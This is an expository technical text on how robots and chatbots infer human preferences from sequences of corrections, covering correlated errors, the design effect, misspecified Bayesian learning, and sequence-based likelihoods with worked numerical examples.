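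More direct evidence comes from *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), in which 11 people supervised a grocery-collecting robot while tracking a moving ball with a mouse. Each person completed 60 trials and rated their trust in the robot after each one. They could interrupt the robot at any point and collect the item themselves with a joystick. Average trust was 7.4 after the robot succeeded by itself, 6.6 after it failed and 6.2 after the person interrupted it.

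The researchers fitted a model in which trust carries over from one trial to the next:

new trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the latest trial

For an item that was hard to reach, the effect on trust was +0.78 after a success, −0.43 after a failure and −0.12 after an interruption. An interruption therefore leaves trust 0.9 points lower than a success would have. In the model, this difference reduces the odds that people let the robot continue on the next hard item by about a sixth, so one intervention makes another more likely even if the next item is no harder.

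The effect is modest and the sample small. People chose when to interrupt, so something else, such as a clumsy movement by the robot, may have caused both the interruption and the loss of trust. The model predicts only whether a person will step in. It doesn't address whether an earlier correction changes what a later one means, as it does when someone fixes a side effect of their own push. User studies that compare learning from the whole sequence with learning from each correction separately are closer to that question, but they mainly measure how well the robot learns.

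### Is the variation only noise?

Errors that depend on the robot's history would not average out the way random errors do, because everyone who had seen that history would tend to err in the same direction. If people erred only because they were tired, distracted or clumsy, a learner could use a lower β, the parameter that already allows for random mistakes in the noisily rational model, and wait for the errors to average out.

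Noise partly explains which correction a person gives next. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised three simulated tasks and tended to intervene when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, according to a reference measure of how much each action helped.

Ji and Chen give an example that could support either view. They analysed ratings from 50 people who watched software agents learn three games: bowling, a treasure hunt, and hide and seek. One participant often gave very different ratings to two clips that looked almost the same but were at least 100 timesteps apart. Ji and Chen think people's standards shift, so that wandering earns praise early on and criticism once the agent should know where to go. They also list fatigue and lapses of attention as sources of inconsistent feedback.

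The person could also be applying the same standard throughout, because each clip contains only three frames and may not show what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent that enters an empty room is exploring the first time but wasting time the third, and the frames may look identical.

Ji and Chen's remedy is to compare ratings only within five-second windows, and agents performed worse without this restriction. If each rating's error were independent of the others, ratings five seconds apart would be no easier to compare than ratings five minutes apart. The window's benefit therefore suggests that some of the variation builds up slowly. Either shifting standards or growing fatigue would have this effect.

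Experiments can separate these explanations. Fatigue depends on how long a person has been working, whereas feedback based on improvement depends on how the learner is doing. MacGlashan and colleagues note that either could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as time went on. If a robot suddenly got worse late in a session, a trainer who had cut back on feedback because it was doing well should start responding again, but a tired one might not. Experiments also need to check memory, because forgetting can make ratings inconsistent too. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) asked people who had rated a series of items whether they remembered how the first compared with the last.

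Random assignment could test whether one correction depends on another, and it is the best safeguard against mistaking noise for an effect of history. Suppose people are randomly assigned to two groups, given the same instructions, and shown a robot holding a mug at the same height and tilt. In one group the person's own previous push caused the tilt, while in the other the robot tilted the mug on its own. Random errors would make individual pushes differ, but not the average push in each group. If the averages differed, the earlier correction would matter even with the goal and the robot's current behaviour held fixed.

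The shape-sorting recordings could provide a first, less controlled look at what shapes the next correction. Participants were free to correct the robot again after it replanned, but Wang and colleagues analysed only the first correction in each trial.

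## Why does assuming independence make a learner overconfident or self-contradictory?

A learner that multiplies the likelihoods of dependent corrections as if they were independent can count the same evidence several times, read a correction as evidence for the opposite of what the person wants, or infer preferences that contradict one another. The worked examples below use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

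### Counting the same evidence several times

Suppose a robot is trying to work out whether a person wants a mug lower or higher. It starts out thinking both are equally likely, and then she pushes its arm down five times. Each push is three times as likely if she wants the mug lower than if she wants it higher. If the robot assumes the pushes are independent, it multiplies the odds to get 3⁵ = 243 to 1, so it is 99.6% sure she wants the mug lower.

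But perhaps she is sitting in a low chair, and her hand drags the robot's arm down a little whenever she touches it. All five pushes then share part of the same error, and the fifth gives the robot less information than the first.

A simple model shows how much less. Record each correction as a number x, the distance the arm moved down. On average x is m under A and −m under B. Each correction also has a random error that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and the errors of any two corrections have correlation ρ. For a single correction, the logarithm of the odds for A over B is

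log-odds = 2m x / σ²

With n corrections, the robot can work from their average, x̄, because every pair of errors is equally correlated and the average therefore holds all the information about A and B. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of size σ², one per correction, and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

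Var(x̄) = (σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Putting x̄ and its variance in place of x and σ² gives

log-odds = n × (2m x̄ / σ²) / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A learner that assumes independence computes only the part before the division sign. The correct log-odds are smaller by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With five corrections and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Assuming independence gives odds of 243 to 1, which would make the robot 99.6% sure. The natural logarithm of 243 is 5.49, and dividing it by 3 gives 1.83, which corresponds to odds of about 6.2 to 1, so the robot should be only 86% sure.

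The same divisor defines the effective number of corrections, which is how many independent corrections would carry as much information as the dependent ones received:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here it is 5/3, or about 1.7. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two corrections, so the odds in this example can never exceed 9 to 1:

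| Corrections received | Effective number | Odds assuming independence | Correct odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 9 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 243 to 1 | 6.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | a 48-digit number to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |

The formula is old. Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many extra students a trial needs when whole seminar groups receive the same teaching. In most such trials the correlation lies between 0 and 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 would make five corrections worth only about 2.8 independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the general bell-curve case and calls the upper limits on precision "remarkably low".

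Agreement alone doesn't make ρ high, because ρ is only the correlation that remains once θ and the robot's current behaviour are known. ρ can also be negative, as when someone overshoots and then pulls back, making errors that partly cancel. With ρ at −0.1, five corrections carry as much information as 8.3 independent ones, so a learner that assumes independence is less confident than it should be.

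The robot studies described earlier do not estimate ρ for people's corrections, so the 0.5 above is a guess. The best recent measurements come from language models used as judges, whose votes are easy to collect and check against trusted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

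Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better under a statistical test that treated every vote as independent, but not under a test that counted each question once.

People may be less alike than language models. Kohli's figure for human annotators on three such datasets is between 4.0 and 5.8, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But those were different people answering the same question, whereas one person who corrects a robot five times makes every push from the same chair, with the same habits and misunderstandings.

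Shared conditions could also link the judgements of different people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that when workers rate chatbot answers under the same stress, their ratings may shift in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. They also separate two effects. Correlated errors reduce the effective number of ratings, but if stress pushes most people's ratings the same way, the average will be wrong even when the ratings are independent.

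### Many comparisons from one ranking

Designers can create dependence by turning one human judgement into many training examples. This happened in the previous sections when robots counted a long shove once per timestep, or turned one correction into 30 preference pairs. If each of 30 pairs favours option A by 1.2 to 1, multiplying the odds as if the pairs were independent gives 237 to 1. If the pairs' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correct odds are still about 1.2 to 1.

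OpenAI ran into a version of this problem when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired people to compare responses and used their choices to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked people to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

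At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They then kept all the pairs from a prompt together as a single training item and divided their combined loss by the number of pairs:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × sum over pairs of log σ(score of preferred response − score of other response)

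Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the loss is averaged over prompts. Accuracy on unseen comparisons improved a lot. Training also took less compute, because the model processed each response only once per prompt.

The division also stops long rankings from dominating the total loss. Without it, prompts with more responses contribute more just because they generate more pairs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A nine-response ranking would count six times as much as a four-response one.

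The InstructGPT result is often a good warning, but it doesn't cleanly measure the harm done by assuming independence. The researchers explain it partly by repetition. In the shuffled dataset, each response could be used in up to K − 1 separate updates, and their reward model was prone to overfitting whenever it was trained on the same text more than once. They did not test whether correlated judgements would also cause overfitting without repeated text.

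A learner that treats the pairwise comparisons in a ranking as independent counts too much evidence because it reserves probability for answers that a ranking cannot give. Three separate yes-or-no comparisons among responses X, Y and Z have eight possible outcomes, but only six of them are rankings. In the other two, the preferences form a cycle, such as X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, which someone who puts the three responses in order cannot produce.

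Suppose the learner is deciding whether the three responses are worth 1, 0 and −1 or are all equally good, and a person ranks them in the order 1, 0, −1. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of noisily rational choices: the person picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. This ranking has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49 if the responses differ in value and 1/6 if they don't, so it favours a difference by 2.9 to 1. If the learner instead treats the ranking as three independent pairwise comparisons, the probabilities are 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.47 and 1/8, and the ranking favours a difference by 3.8 to 1.

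Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the correct weights as data accumulates, provided that people rank according to Plackett–Luce and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The estimate is less precise than one based on whole rankings. So this kind of double counting wastes information and can exaggerate certainty, but it doesn't lead the learner to the wrong weights in the long run, whereas compensation can.

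### Reading a push backwards

Two robot arms hold a bag, and a person can push each arm once towards the goal. Pushing one arm gains 1 unit of progress but also squeezes the bag by 1 unit. Pushing the other arm gains another unit of progress and undoes the squeeze. This example simplifies the grocery-bag task that Li and colleagues gave to people.

The robot considers two explanations. In the first, which is true, the weights are 1 for progress and −2 for squeeze, so the person dislikes squeezing. In the second, the weights are 1 and 0, so she doesn't care about squeezing. β is 1. She pushes the left arm and then the right.

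A learner that scores each push separately asks what else she could have done at that moment. Before the first push she has three options. Each reward below is the change the option makes, and the number after it is its exponential:

| First choice | Progress | Squeeze | True weights | Rival weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.00 |
| Push left arm | +1 | +1 | −1 → 0.37 | 1 → 2.72 |
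| Push right arm | +1 | +1 | −1 → 0.37 | 1 → 2.72 |
| Sum | | | 1.74 | 6.44 |

The probability of pushing the left arm is 0.37/1.74 = 0.21 under the true weights and 2.72/6.44 = 0.42 under the rival. Two options remain for the second choice:

| Second choice | Progress | Squeeze | True weights | Rival weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.00 |
| Push right arm | +1 | −1 | 3 → 20.09 | 1 → 2.72 |
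| Sum | | | 21.09 | 3.72 |

The probabilities are now 0.95 under the true weights and 0.73 under the rival. Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps gives 0.202 for the true weights and 0.309 for the rival, so the learner favours the wrong explanation by 1.53 to 1.

The second push, the repair, favours the true weights, but not by enough to outweigh the first push, which is twice as likely under the rival weights. The second push would have to be more than twice as likely under the true weights as under the rival weights. It can't be, because its probability under the rival weights is already 0.73 and no probability can exceed 1.

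Now suppose the person plans both pushes together and judges a plan by its result. She has five plans to choose from:

| Plan | Progress | Squeeze | True weights | Rival weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never push | 0 | 0 | 0 → 1.00 | 0 → 1.00 |
| Left only | 1 | 1 | −1 → 0.37 | 1 → 2.72 |
| Right only | 1 | 1 | −1 → 0.37 | 1 → 2.72 |
| Left, then right | 2 | 0 | 2 → 7.39 | 2 → 7.39 |
| Right, then left | 2 | 0 | 2 → 7.39 | 2 → 7.39 |
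| Sum | | | 16.51 | 21.21 |

Her plan has a probability of 7.39/16.51 = 0.447 under the true weights and 7.39/21.21 = 0.348 under the rival weights, which favours the true weights by 1.28 to 1. The finished plan earns the same reward under both, so all the evidence comes from the plans she didn't choose. Someone who doesn't mind squeezing might well have stopped after one push. The odds also depend on how many alternatives are counted, and treating the two orders as a single plan would raise them to about 1.5 to 1. Scoring only the result assumes that a brief squeeze does no damage, which would be wrong for a bag of eggs.

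If the person does the same thing in ten tasks, the learner that treats each correction separately reaches odds of about 70 to 1 in favor of the wrong explanation, while the learner that scores plans reaches odds of about 12 to 1 in favor of the right one.

Scaling down the evidence would have fixed the low-chair example, but it doesn't help here. Dividing the log-odds by 3 turns odds of 70 to 1 into about 4 to 1, still in favor of the wrong explanation. An effective number of corrections adjusts only the strength of the evidence, so it can't change which explanation the evidence favors.

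Another way to describe the mistake is that the separate learner is wrong about the person's options. It assumes that she chose between single pushes, when she was choosing between plans. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this general kind of error. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper packet, which holds more, will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

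In one test, simulated people demonstrated routes through a grid with patches of lava. The robot tended to become overconfident when it left out routes that the person had considered, and underconfident when it included routes she hadn't. Both results hold for cases in which the best route was on both the person's list of options and the robot's. When each list had routes that the other lacked and the best route was only on the robot's, the errors were sometimes far worse. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst possible one for her real wishes, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants. The test used full demonstrations, not corrections, but it shows that a wrong list of alternatives can cause systematic errors as well as noise.

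### Preferences that contradict each other

A user asks a chatbot for an article and gets 600 words. She types "shorter" and gets 150, then types "you cut too much" and gets 300.

A common way to learn from such a conversation is to assume that each revision is better than the draft before it. This produces two preference pairs, 150 words over 600 and 300 words over 150. If the learner's only feature is length, the first pair teaches it to prefer shorter articles and the second to prefer longer ones.

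No weight on length can satisfy both, so the learner has to treat one of the votes as a mistake. Measure length in hundreds of words and let θ be its weight. Under the noisily rational model with β at 1, the probability of seeing both votes is

σ(−4.5θ) × σ(1.5θ)

because the drafts in the first pair differ by 450 words and those in the second by 150. This is highest when θ is about −0.30. The first pair wins because its drafts are further apart. With that weight, the learner gives a 61% chance that the user prefers 150 words to 300, just after she complained that 150 was too few. It also gives its highest score to an empty page.

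The user hasn't contradicted herself, since she may be judging each draft by how far it is from a target length. Any target between 225 and 375 words is consistent with both pairs. Part of the contradiction therefore comes from a poor choice of feature, and a designer could remove that part without modelling sequences.

A better feature doesn't fix the first pair, though. Suppose her target is 400 words. The 600-word draft misses it by 200 and the 150-word draft by 250, so the first revision made the article worse. Her request for "shorter" was sincere, but the learner built a false pair from it by assuming that the chatbot had carried it out well.

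Her second message is evidence about that assumption, but a learner that treats the pairs as independent never uses it to re-examine the first pair. It keeps excluding a target of 400 words, although she never ruled that out. Taken literally, her two messages mean only that 600 words are too many and 150 too few, so any target in between is possible. The second pair has a similar weakness, because the jump from 150 to 300 words would have overshot a target of 200.

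### What more corrections do to a wrong model

Statisticians have known since the 1960s that even a large amount of data may not correct these problems. Their results apply to any Bayesian learner whose model of the world is wrong, including one that ignores real dependence between corrections.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a model predicts what really happens. It is the average, over everything that could be observed, of the log ratio between an observation's true probability and the probability the model gives it. A perfect model scores zero. When two explanations compete and the observations are independent, each observation increases the log-odds between them, on average, by the difference in their divergences. The learner therefore moves towards the explanation with the smallest divergence, whether or not it is true.

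The two-arm example shows how the truth can lose. Treat each two-push task as one observation, and suppose that the person really does choose plans by their results, using the true weights. She then completes both pushes in about 89% of tasks, makes only one push in about 4% and makes none in about 6%. For the learner that scores pushes separately, these outcomes have very different meanings:

- both pushes favour the rival by 1.53 to 1;
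- one push favours the rival by about 11 to 1;
- no push favours the truth by about 3.7 to 1.

Each task favours the rival by a geometric mean of 1.5 to 1, so the failure doesn't depend on an unlucky run of ten identical tasks. This robot becomes more certain that the person doesn't mind squeezing as she corrects it more.

A list of only two candidates is artificially short. If the robot could choose any weight for squeezing and kept the weight on progress at 1, it would settle at about −0.36. It would learn that squeezing is bad but underestimate how bad by a factor of more than five.

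Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that in such cases, for smooth models and under some technical conditions, the whole posterior becomes a narrow bell curve centred near the weights with the smallest divergence. A learner would normally report the width of that curve as its uncertainty, but they showed that the width can be wrong too. In their example, the learner assumes that measurements have a variance of 1 when the real variance is σ². If σ² is 4, an interval that should contain the best-fitting value 95% of the time does so only 67% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that the gap between the stated and actual coverage can be arbitrarily large.

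The same arithmetic applies to the woman in the low chair if the robot is estimating how far she wants the mug moved. With five corrections and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is three times what a learner that assumes independence calculates, and the learner's 95% interval contains the true value 74% of the time. With a hundred corrections, it does so 22% of the time. More corrections shrink the interval but not the error that all the pushes share, so they make the learner's stated confidence less trustworthy.

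Kleijn and van der Vaart worked mainly with observations that really are independent, while *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) covers dependent ones. Under its conditions, the likelihood of every explanation shrinks exponentially relative to that of the true process, at a rate set by the explanation's divergence from that process. The explanation whose likelihood shrinks most slowly comes to dominate. One condition is that long-run averages settle to a stable rate. A permanent error shared by every push can violate this condition, because the average then depends on which error the person has.

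A learner with a wrong model may also never settle on one explanation. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain more than one explanation. It also gives an example in which the posterior never settles into a stable distribution over that set.

Suppose a chatbot's article drafts miss a user's target length at random, too long half the time and too short the other half. The learner considers only "shorter is better" and "longer is better", and each complaint favours one of them by 3 to 1. Both explanations are equally wrong, so the learner should favour neither. But a hundred random complaints could easily split 55 to 45, and the ten extra complaints on one side give odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. After a few hundred more complaints, the learner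 could be just as certain of the opposite explanation.

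## How can a robot learn from the whole sequence of corrections?

A robot can account for links between pushes by estimating how likely a person with given reward weights would be to make the whole series. Li and colleagues built a learner that does this and tested it with two robot arms and a bag of groceries. Hoegerman and Losey later kept the idea but replaced its roughest approximation.

### The grocery-bag task

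In the full version of the task, the robot's two arms are about to set the bag down on the wet right side of the table, but the person wants it on the left. At the start, the robot has the wrong destination and doesn't know that the bag is too full to squeeze or stretch.

The person can push only one arm at a time, so they can't avoid distorting the bag somewhat. Pushing the right arm first squeezes it, and pushing the left arm first stretches it.

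Before this work, the alternative to scoring each push separately was to wait until the person had finished and learn from the final trajectory, the motion produced by all the pushes together. A robot that waits learns too late to improve at the current task. The final trajectory can also mislead it, because a person who fixes one arm at a time may leave a motion that avoids the obstacles in some stretches and keeps the bag in shape in others, without doing both throughout.

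### A score for the whole series

Like the single-correction update, the method of Li and colleagues turns each push into a corrected trajectory by bending a planned one. The difference is in which trajectory it bends:

ξ₁ = ξ₀ + μ A⁻¹ a₁

ξ_t = ξ_{t−1} + μ A⁻¹ a_t

Here ξ₀ is the robot's original plan, a_t is the force of push number t, and μ and A⁻¹ mean the same as before. Each push bends the plan produced by the previous push, so the squeeze from the first push is still there when the person makes the second push to undo it.

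The robot then gives the whole series of K pushes a single score, which Li and colleagues call the accumulated evidence:

D(θ) = sum over t of δ^(K−t) × R(ξ_t, θ) − λ × sum over t of ‖a_t‖²

R(ξ_t, θ) is the reward of the trajectory after push t. The discount δ, normally between 0 and 1, makes earlier trajectories count for less. With three pushes and δ = 0.5, the trajectories have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The second sum is the total effort of the pushes, and λ sets its weight.

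The score is based on the assumption that people care about the intermediate trajectories as well as the last one, and that they don't like to push more than they need to. They therefore won't crush the groceries on the way to a good result just to save a push. The discount δ sets how much temporary damage a person will accept. If δ is 0, only the last trajectory counts, and the person may do anything to the bag before then. If δ is 1, squeezing the bag after the first push is as bad as squeezing it at the end.

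To turn the score into a likelihood, the robot assumes that the person is noisily rational about whole series of pushes:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) = exp(D(θ)) / Z(θ)

The normaliser Z(θ) is now an integral over every series of K pushes that the person could have made. Nobody can compute it exactly, so Li and colleagues replace it with its largest term. If D*(θ) is the best score that any series of K pushes could earn under the weights θ, then

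P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ) − D*(θ))

For each candidate θ, the robot compares the person's series of corrections with the best possible series for someone with weights θ. The likelihood is 1 if the person's series is as good as the best one, and it falls exponentially as the series gets worse.

The person's actual effort is the same for every θ, so its contribution to D(θ) doesn't affect which θ the robot favors. Effort affects the comparison only through D*(θ), where it limits how hard the imagined person would push. If the robot's original plan was already fine under some θ, the best series of corrections for that θ contains almost no pushing. The real pushes then look wasteful, so the robot judges that θ unlikely.

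### The three learners side by side

Li and colleagues compared their sequence learner with a separate learner and a final-trajectory learner. All three use Bayes' rule and the same features. Only the likelihood differs:

| | Separate | Final trajectory | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood is proportional to | product over t of exp(R(ξ_t, θ) − λ‖ξ_t − current plan‖²) | exp(R(ξ_K, θ) − λ‖ξ_K − ξ₀‖²) | exp(D(θ)) |
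| Alternatives the person could have chosen | Other single corrections at each moment | Other final trajectories | Other series of K pushes |
| Can learn during the task | Yes | No | Yes |

The separate and sequence learners are similar. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the separate learner also ends up with a sum of rewards over the corrected trajectories. Without discounting, the two sums are nearly the same. The learners differ mostly in the normaliser, which compares each push with other pushes in the separate learner and the whole series with other series in the sequence learner.

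An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that pushing the right arm moves the bag clear of the wet patch, which is worth 3 points, but squeezes the bag out of shape. Pushing the left arm afterwards restores its shape. Each push subtracts 1 point for effort, and δ is 0.5. The robot considers two kinds of person: one loses 4 points whenever the bag is out of shape, and the other doesn't care about its shape. The person pushes the right arm and then the left.

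| Series | Rewards, shape matters | Score | Rewards, shape doesn't matter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then left | −1, then 3 | 0.5 | 3, then 3 | 2.5 |
| Right, then nothing | −1, then −1 | −2.5 | 3, then 3 | 3.5 |
| Nothing, then right | 0, then −1 | −2 | 0, then 3 | 2 |
| Left, then right | −4, then 3 | −1 | 0, then 3 | 1 |
| No push | 0, then 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

For someone who cares about the bag's shape, the observed series is the best one available, so its likelihood is 1. Someone who doesn't care could have stopped after the first push and scored 3.5 instead of 2.5, so the likelihood of the series is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The sequence learner correctly favours the hypothesis that the person cares, by 2.7 to 1.

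A robot could instead score each push separately, again comparing it with the best alternative. If shape matters, the first push earns −2 after subtracting effort, while doing nothing would have earned 0. The first push is the best choice if shape doesn't matter, so it favours that wrong explanation by 7.4 to 1. The second push favours the right explanation by only 2.7 to 1, so the robot ends up favouring the wrong one by 2.7 to 1.

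The final-trajectory learner would get this example right if it applied a 1-point penalty for each arm that had moved, because the second push repairs the bag completely. It goes wrong when the repair is incomplete.

The example also shows a weakness in the sequence learner. After the first push, K is 1, and the robot compares that push only with other single pushes. It can't account for a later repair, so at that point it is as wrong as the separate learner, by the same 7.4 to 1. Li and colleagues criticise earlier methods for ignoring the corrections that people are still planning to make, but their own likelihood includes a planned correction only after the person has made it. A robot could fix this by also considering series that continue beyond the latest push, though it would have many more series to search.

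### Working out the best series in advance

Finding D*(θ) is the expensive part. The robot has to decide when the imagined person would push, which is a choice among separate timesteps, and how hard and in which direction, which can vary continuously. Li and colleagues combine random search with ordinary optimisation:

1. Pick K moments at random.
2. Use a gradient-based optimiser to find the forces at those moments that give the highest score.
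3. Keep the result if it beats the best one so far.
4. Repeat with a new set of moments.

The robot can run this search before the task, without a person, because the search uses only the robot's original plan, a candidate θ and the settings δ and λ. It can do this for a selection of candidates and store the results. The best score also depends on the number of pushes, K, so the robot needs to store a value for each pair of θ and K. During the task, it only has to calculate D(θ) for the pushes it feels, look up D*(θ) and subtract.

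After every push, the robot recalculates the likelihood of the whole series, combines it with its original prior, and plans a new trajectory, so a late push can change how the robot interprets an early one. The separate learner cannot do this because it no longer has the earlier pushes.

However, the robot replans after each push, while the formula and the stored search both add every push to the original plan. If the new plan has already moved the bag halfway to the dry side, the person makes the next push in response to that plan, which the score leaves out. The method can therefore represent compensation, but not how people react to what the robot did with their last correction.

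The random search can also miss the best series. The stored value of D*(θ) is then too low, and the robot assigns θ too high a probability. A shortfall of one point raises the odds for that θ by a factor of 2.7, and the error may be larger for some candidates than for others.

### Tests with people

In the first test, fifteen people corrected simulated robots online, choosing one robot at a time and steering it with the arrow keys. The robots were heading for the wrong goal. They also had to avoid a danger zone, take a short route and, in the scenario with two robots, keep a constant distance from each other.

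The sequence learner identified the right objective most often, but with a single robot the final-trajectory learner did about as well. People could correct one robot almost perfectly, so the last trajectory contained nearly everything there was to learn. With two robots, the final-trajectory learner did much worse, because even the best possible corrections would leave a final trajectory that fitted more than one objective.

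For the second test, nine people pushed two real robot arms carrying a grocery bag. Each person gave five series of corrections, 45 series in all, and the robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates.

| Learner | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Correct series out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82.22% ± 21.99 | 37 |
| Final trajectory | 53.33% ± 13.30 | 24 |
| Separate | 31.11% ± 26.99 | 14 |

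Random guessing would be right in a third of the series, or 15 out of 45. The separate learner did no better, even though it learned from every push. Li and colleagues found that it sometimes gave the right objective a high probability at first, then lowered that probability as more corrections came in. The sequence learner gave the right objective a higher probability than the other two throughout. This is better than the invented example would suggest, perhaps because real people squeezed the bag only slightly with their first push.

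Li and colleagues report no significance test, but the standard deviations allow a rough check. Even in the least favourable case, where the people who did best with one learner did worst with the other, a t-test on the nine participants would give a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap between the sequence and separate learners. The p-value for the gap between the sequence and final-trajectory learners would be about 0.05. The first gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and the evidence for the second is a little weaker.

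It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from treating the pushes as a series. The published likelihoods for the separate and final-trajectory learners leave out the normaliser. If the separate learner used a cruder approximation than the sequence learner, such as the one in the 2017 method, that could account for some of its errors. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that varies the normaliser and the independence assumption independently.

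### Why the normaliser needs care

Hoegerman and Losey did exactly that. They also define a likelihood for a whole series of corrected trajectories, S:

P(S | θ) = exp(β × R(S, θ)) / Z(θ)

R(S, θ) is the total reward of the series. One example adds up the rewards of the corrected trajectories and subtracts the squared distance between each trajectory and the one before it. This resembles the accumulated evidence without the discount. As before, the normaliser Z(θ) covers every series the person could have given. If the trajectories were independent, the robot could raise the normaliser for a single trajectory to the power K.

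Existing methods ignore the normaliser, estimate it from random samples, or replace it with its largest term, as Li and colleagues do. Hoegerman and Losey compare these approaches in a simple example where a robot has to learn whether a person wants a cup held horizontally or vertically. The angle s runs from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants the cup horizontal, and s − π/2 if they want it vertical.

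Suppose the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, β is 1, and the robot starts with no preference between the two explanations. Working through these formulas gives:

| Treatment of the normaliser | Probability that the person wants the cup horizontal |
|---|---|
| Exact | 95% |
| Largest term | 83% |
| Ignored | 3% |

If the robot ignores the normaliser here, it concludes that the cup should be vertical whatever the person does, because the best possible reward is −5 for one kind of person and 0 for the other. Hoegerman and Losey show that leaving out the normaliser is safe only if it is the same for every θ. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of fixed length, this requires the possible feature totals to form a sphere centred on zero, which is rare in real tasks.

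Using only the largest term gets the direction right but leaves the robot too cautious. As the cup tilts, someone who wants it horizontal loses reward five times as fast, so few other angles would have been nearly as good for them. A horizontal cup is therefore stronger evidence of that preference than the best alternative alone suggests. With the same shortcut, the robot would have found no evidence in the earlier two-push example, where one plan was the best under both sets of weights.

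The error from this shortcut disappears as β grows and people become more reliable, because a very reliable person almost always chooses the best option. For less reliable people, random sampling tends to be more accurate, but it can miss the best options when there are many to choose from. This is a greater risk for series of pushes, because there are far more possible series than single pushes.

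### Cancelling the normaliser

Hoegerman and Losey avoid calculating the normaliser by using a method from statistics called double Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampling takes small random steps through the possible weights. It usually accepts a step to more probable weights and sometimes accepts one to less probable weights, so in the long run it visits each θ in proportion to its posterior probability. Deciding whether to accept a step from θ to θ′ requires the ratio of their posteriors, which contains Z(θ)/Z(θ′).

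The double version gets around this by inventing a person:

1. Propose new weights θ′ close to the current weights θ.
2. Simulate an imaginary series of corrections, S′, from a person whose weights are θ′.
3. Calculate the ratio below, and move to θ′ with that probability, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.
4. Repeat many times. The weights visited along the way approximate the posterior.

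ratio = [P(θ′) / P(θ)] × exp(β[R(S, θ′) − R(S, θ)]) × exp(β[R(S′, θ) − R(S′, θ′)])

The middle factor measures how much better θ′ suits the real corrections. The last factor measures how much better θ suits the imaginary ones, and on average it equals Z(θ)/Z(θ′), which the robot couldn't calculate. If θ′ gives high rewards to everything, it does so for both series, and the advantage cancels out.

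Step 2 needs a second round of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which gives the method its name. This inner round is easier than the outer one because θ′ stays fixed while the robot varies the corrections, so the normaliser cancels.

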